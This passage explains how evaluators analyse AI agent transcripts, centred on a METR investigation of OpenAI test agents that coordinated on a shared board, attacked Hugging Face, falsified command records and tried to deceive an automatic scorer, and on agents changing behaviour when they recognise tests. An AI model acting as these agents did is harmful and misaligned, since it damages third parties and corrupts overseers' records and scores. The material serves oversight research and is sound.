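The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on tasks such as web browsing, data analysis, software engineering and scientific research. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that average pass rates can hide important differences. For example, an agent may fail because a tool is broken or because it refuses the task, and neither failure shows a lack of ability. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI searched 6,390 transcripts for refusals, tool faults and distinctive kinds of failure.

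Transluce's tool Docent combines search with clustering. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model first reads each transcript separately and answers a fixed question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. A second step groups the answers by cause. The StarCraft II work described earlier clustered trajectories by numerical scores, whereas Docent clusters a model's descriptions of transcripts, so an error in a description carries over into the clusters.

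The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used language models to look for cheating in its tests. Such a search can cover every transcript in the log, but it cannot find behaviour that the tests never prompted. The overseer therefore still needs a coverage goal, which can list types of task and conditions such as a broken tool, contradictory instructions or a task with no solution.

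### Checking a model's labels against human readers

A model's labels are only useful if they match what careful human readers would conclude. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, an open-source tool built with AISI, lets users test an automatic search on examples that people have labelled. Docent stores human judgements of particular runs, and Transluce describes how users can turn a vague term such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for the model to follow. AISI says its tool Transect helps evaluators check their interpretation against the transcript.

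Liu and colleagues had two people and GPT-5 independently assign commands to phases. If all three gave the same label, Liu and colleagues kept it. Otherwise, the two people discussed the case, taking GPT-5's reasoning into account, and chose the label.

The rate of agreement between the model and human readers is misleading for rare behaviour. If 5 per cent of transcripts contain cheating, a model that never reports cheating will agree with the readers 95 per cent of the time. People should also read some transcripts the model did not flag. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,300 transcripts. People read 50 of the flagged ones and confirm 40, then read 100 of the other 1,200 and find 3 that the model missed. The estimate is 80 correct flags and 36 missed cases, so the model found about 69 per cent of the cheating. But with only 3 missed cases in the sample, the true number could be from about 7 to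 100.

### Reading the logs of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

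Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading:

1. The OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as altering records or considering whether to alert a human. It explained each relevant entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
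2. Agents running on the same model read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, followed up some of them in the transcripts, and wrote reports.
3. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

METR also estimated how complete its log was. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen because they showed signs of the attack. When OpenAI later tried to trace about 300 messages about the attack, it could link only a quarter of them to agents in that set. After receiving a much larger set, METR drew 100 messages at random and found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases, and the probable author in about six more. This check isn't necessary in Frogger, because the simulator records every step.

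The automatic searches returned false positives and missed real cases. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine. Another search found 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of a command or its output, but it missed others, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Results also varied with the criteria used: at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts under narrow criteria, while earlier estimates with looser criteria gave around 50 per cent.

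The large number of agents can also make the result look more certain than it is. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, but they were reading one another's messages, so their choices were not independent observations. Another run of the same test might have turned out very differently.

### What the investigators could infer about motive

The agents had to obtain secret data by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve this way. Agents given these tasks looked instead for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked.

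This conclusion rests partly on an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives they expressed and could assign several to each agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
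| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents average 3.7 motives each, so the labels don't show which mattered most. When asked for a main motive, the model chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR says that it had no time to inspect these labels closely and that the two motives were often hard to distinguish.

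The messages support METR's conclusion, because much of the work that agents assigned to one another also concerned deceiving the scorer. A stronger test would change the supposed cause by running the same agents again with a credible statement that only the final answer counts, to see whether they still attacked. The investigators had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use.

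GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the transcripts, may also have biased the conclusions. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a harmless description of a malicious change to a program, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. About 5 per cent of the agents involved also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

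### When the agent recognises a test

Unlike the Frogger agents, a language model can recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. The agents in METR's investigation had read the research paper about their benchmark and concluded from it that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the data in a forbidden way. OpenAI ran no such check, but the belief still affected the agents' behaviour. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7 per cent, contain falsified records, all apparently small trials of a technique for deceiving the scorer.

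That figure measures how the agents responded to a test they knew about, not how often a model recognises a disguised test. It also shows that a belief about scoring can produce behaviour that might not occur in ordinary use, where an agent may have no scorer to deceive.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose an agent recognises 80 per cent of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats in 5 per cent of the rest. The log shows cheating in 1 per cent of runs. If the agent never mistakes ordinary use for a test, it will cheat in 5 per cent of ordinary runs. More runs of the same tests would only make the 1 per cent estimate more precise.

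Inspect Scout can search transcripts for signs that an agent suspects it is being tested, but an agent may suspect this without writing it down. The overseer can also run the same tasks with and without the details that reveal a test. A difference in behaviour would show that the agent responds to those details. If there is no difference, the agent may still have recognised both versions as tests from other details.

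### Is the written reasoning reliable?

In METR's investigation, agents were often frank in their written reasoning. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, then continued. One of the twelve searches was for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer, and it found no evidence of this. The record of actions was less trustworthy in places. One agent gave a command that should have displayed "REAL", but the transcript shows a different output, which the agent described in its reasoning as a successful test of the falsification technique.

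An admission of this kind is fairly strong evidence, especially if the agent's actions fit it. Stated plans are weaker evidence. One agent wrote that it would go through with an experiment likely to ruin its own task, but METR could not confirm that it did. An agent's reasoning can also reflect a sincere but false belief, as it did with the scorer.

The absence of a suspicious thought proves much less. METR found little reasoning about hiding from humans, but had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to search for such reasoning. Agents may also have reasons that they don't write down. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automatic review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading, which METR could not have answered from the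 transcripts.

How frank agents are in their reasoning may also depend on how they were trained. METR suggests that the agents may have been unconcerned about their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If a developer penalised suspicious thoughts, an agent could learn to leave them out and still behave in the same way. An overseer using the reasoning as evidence therefore needs to know whether training rewarded or penalised its content.
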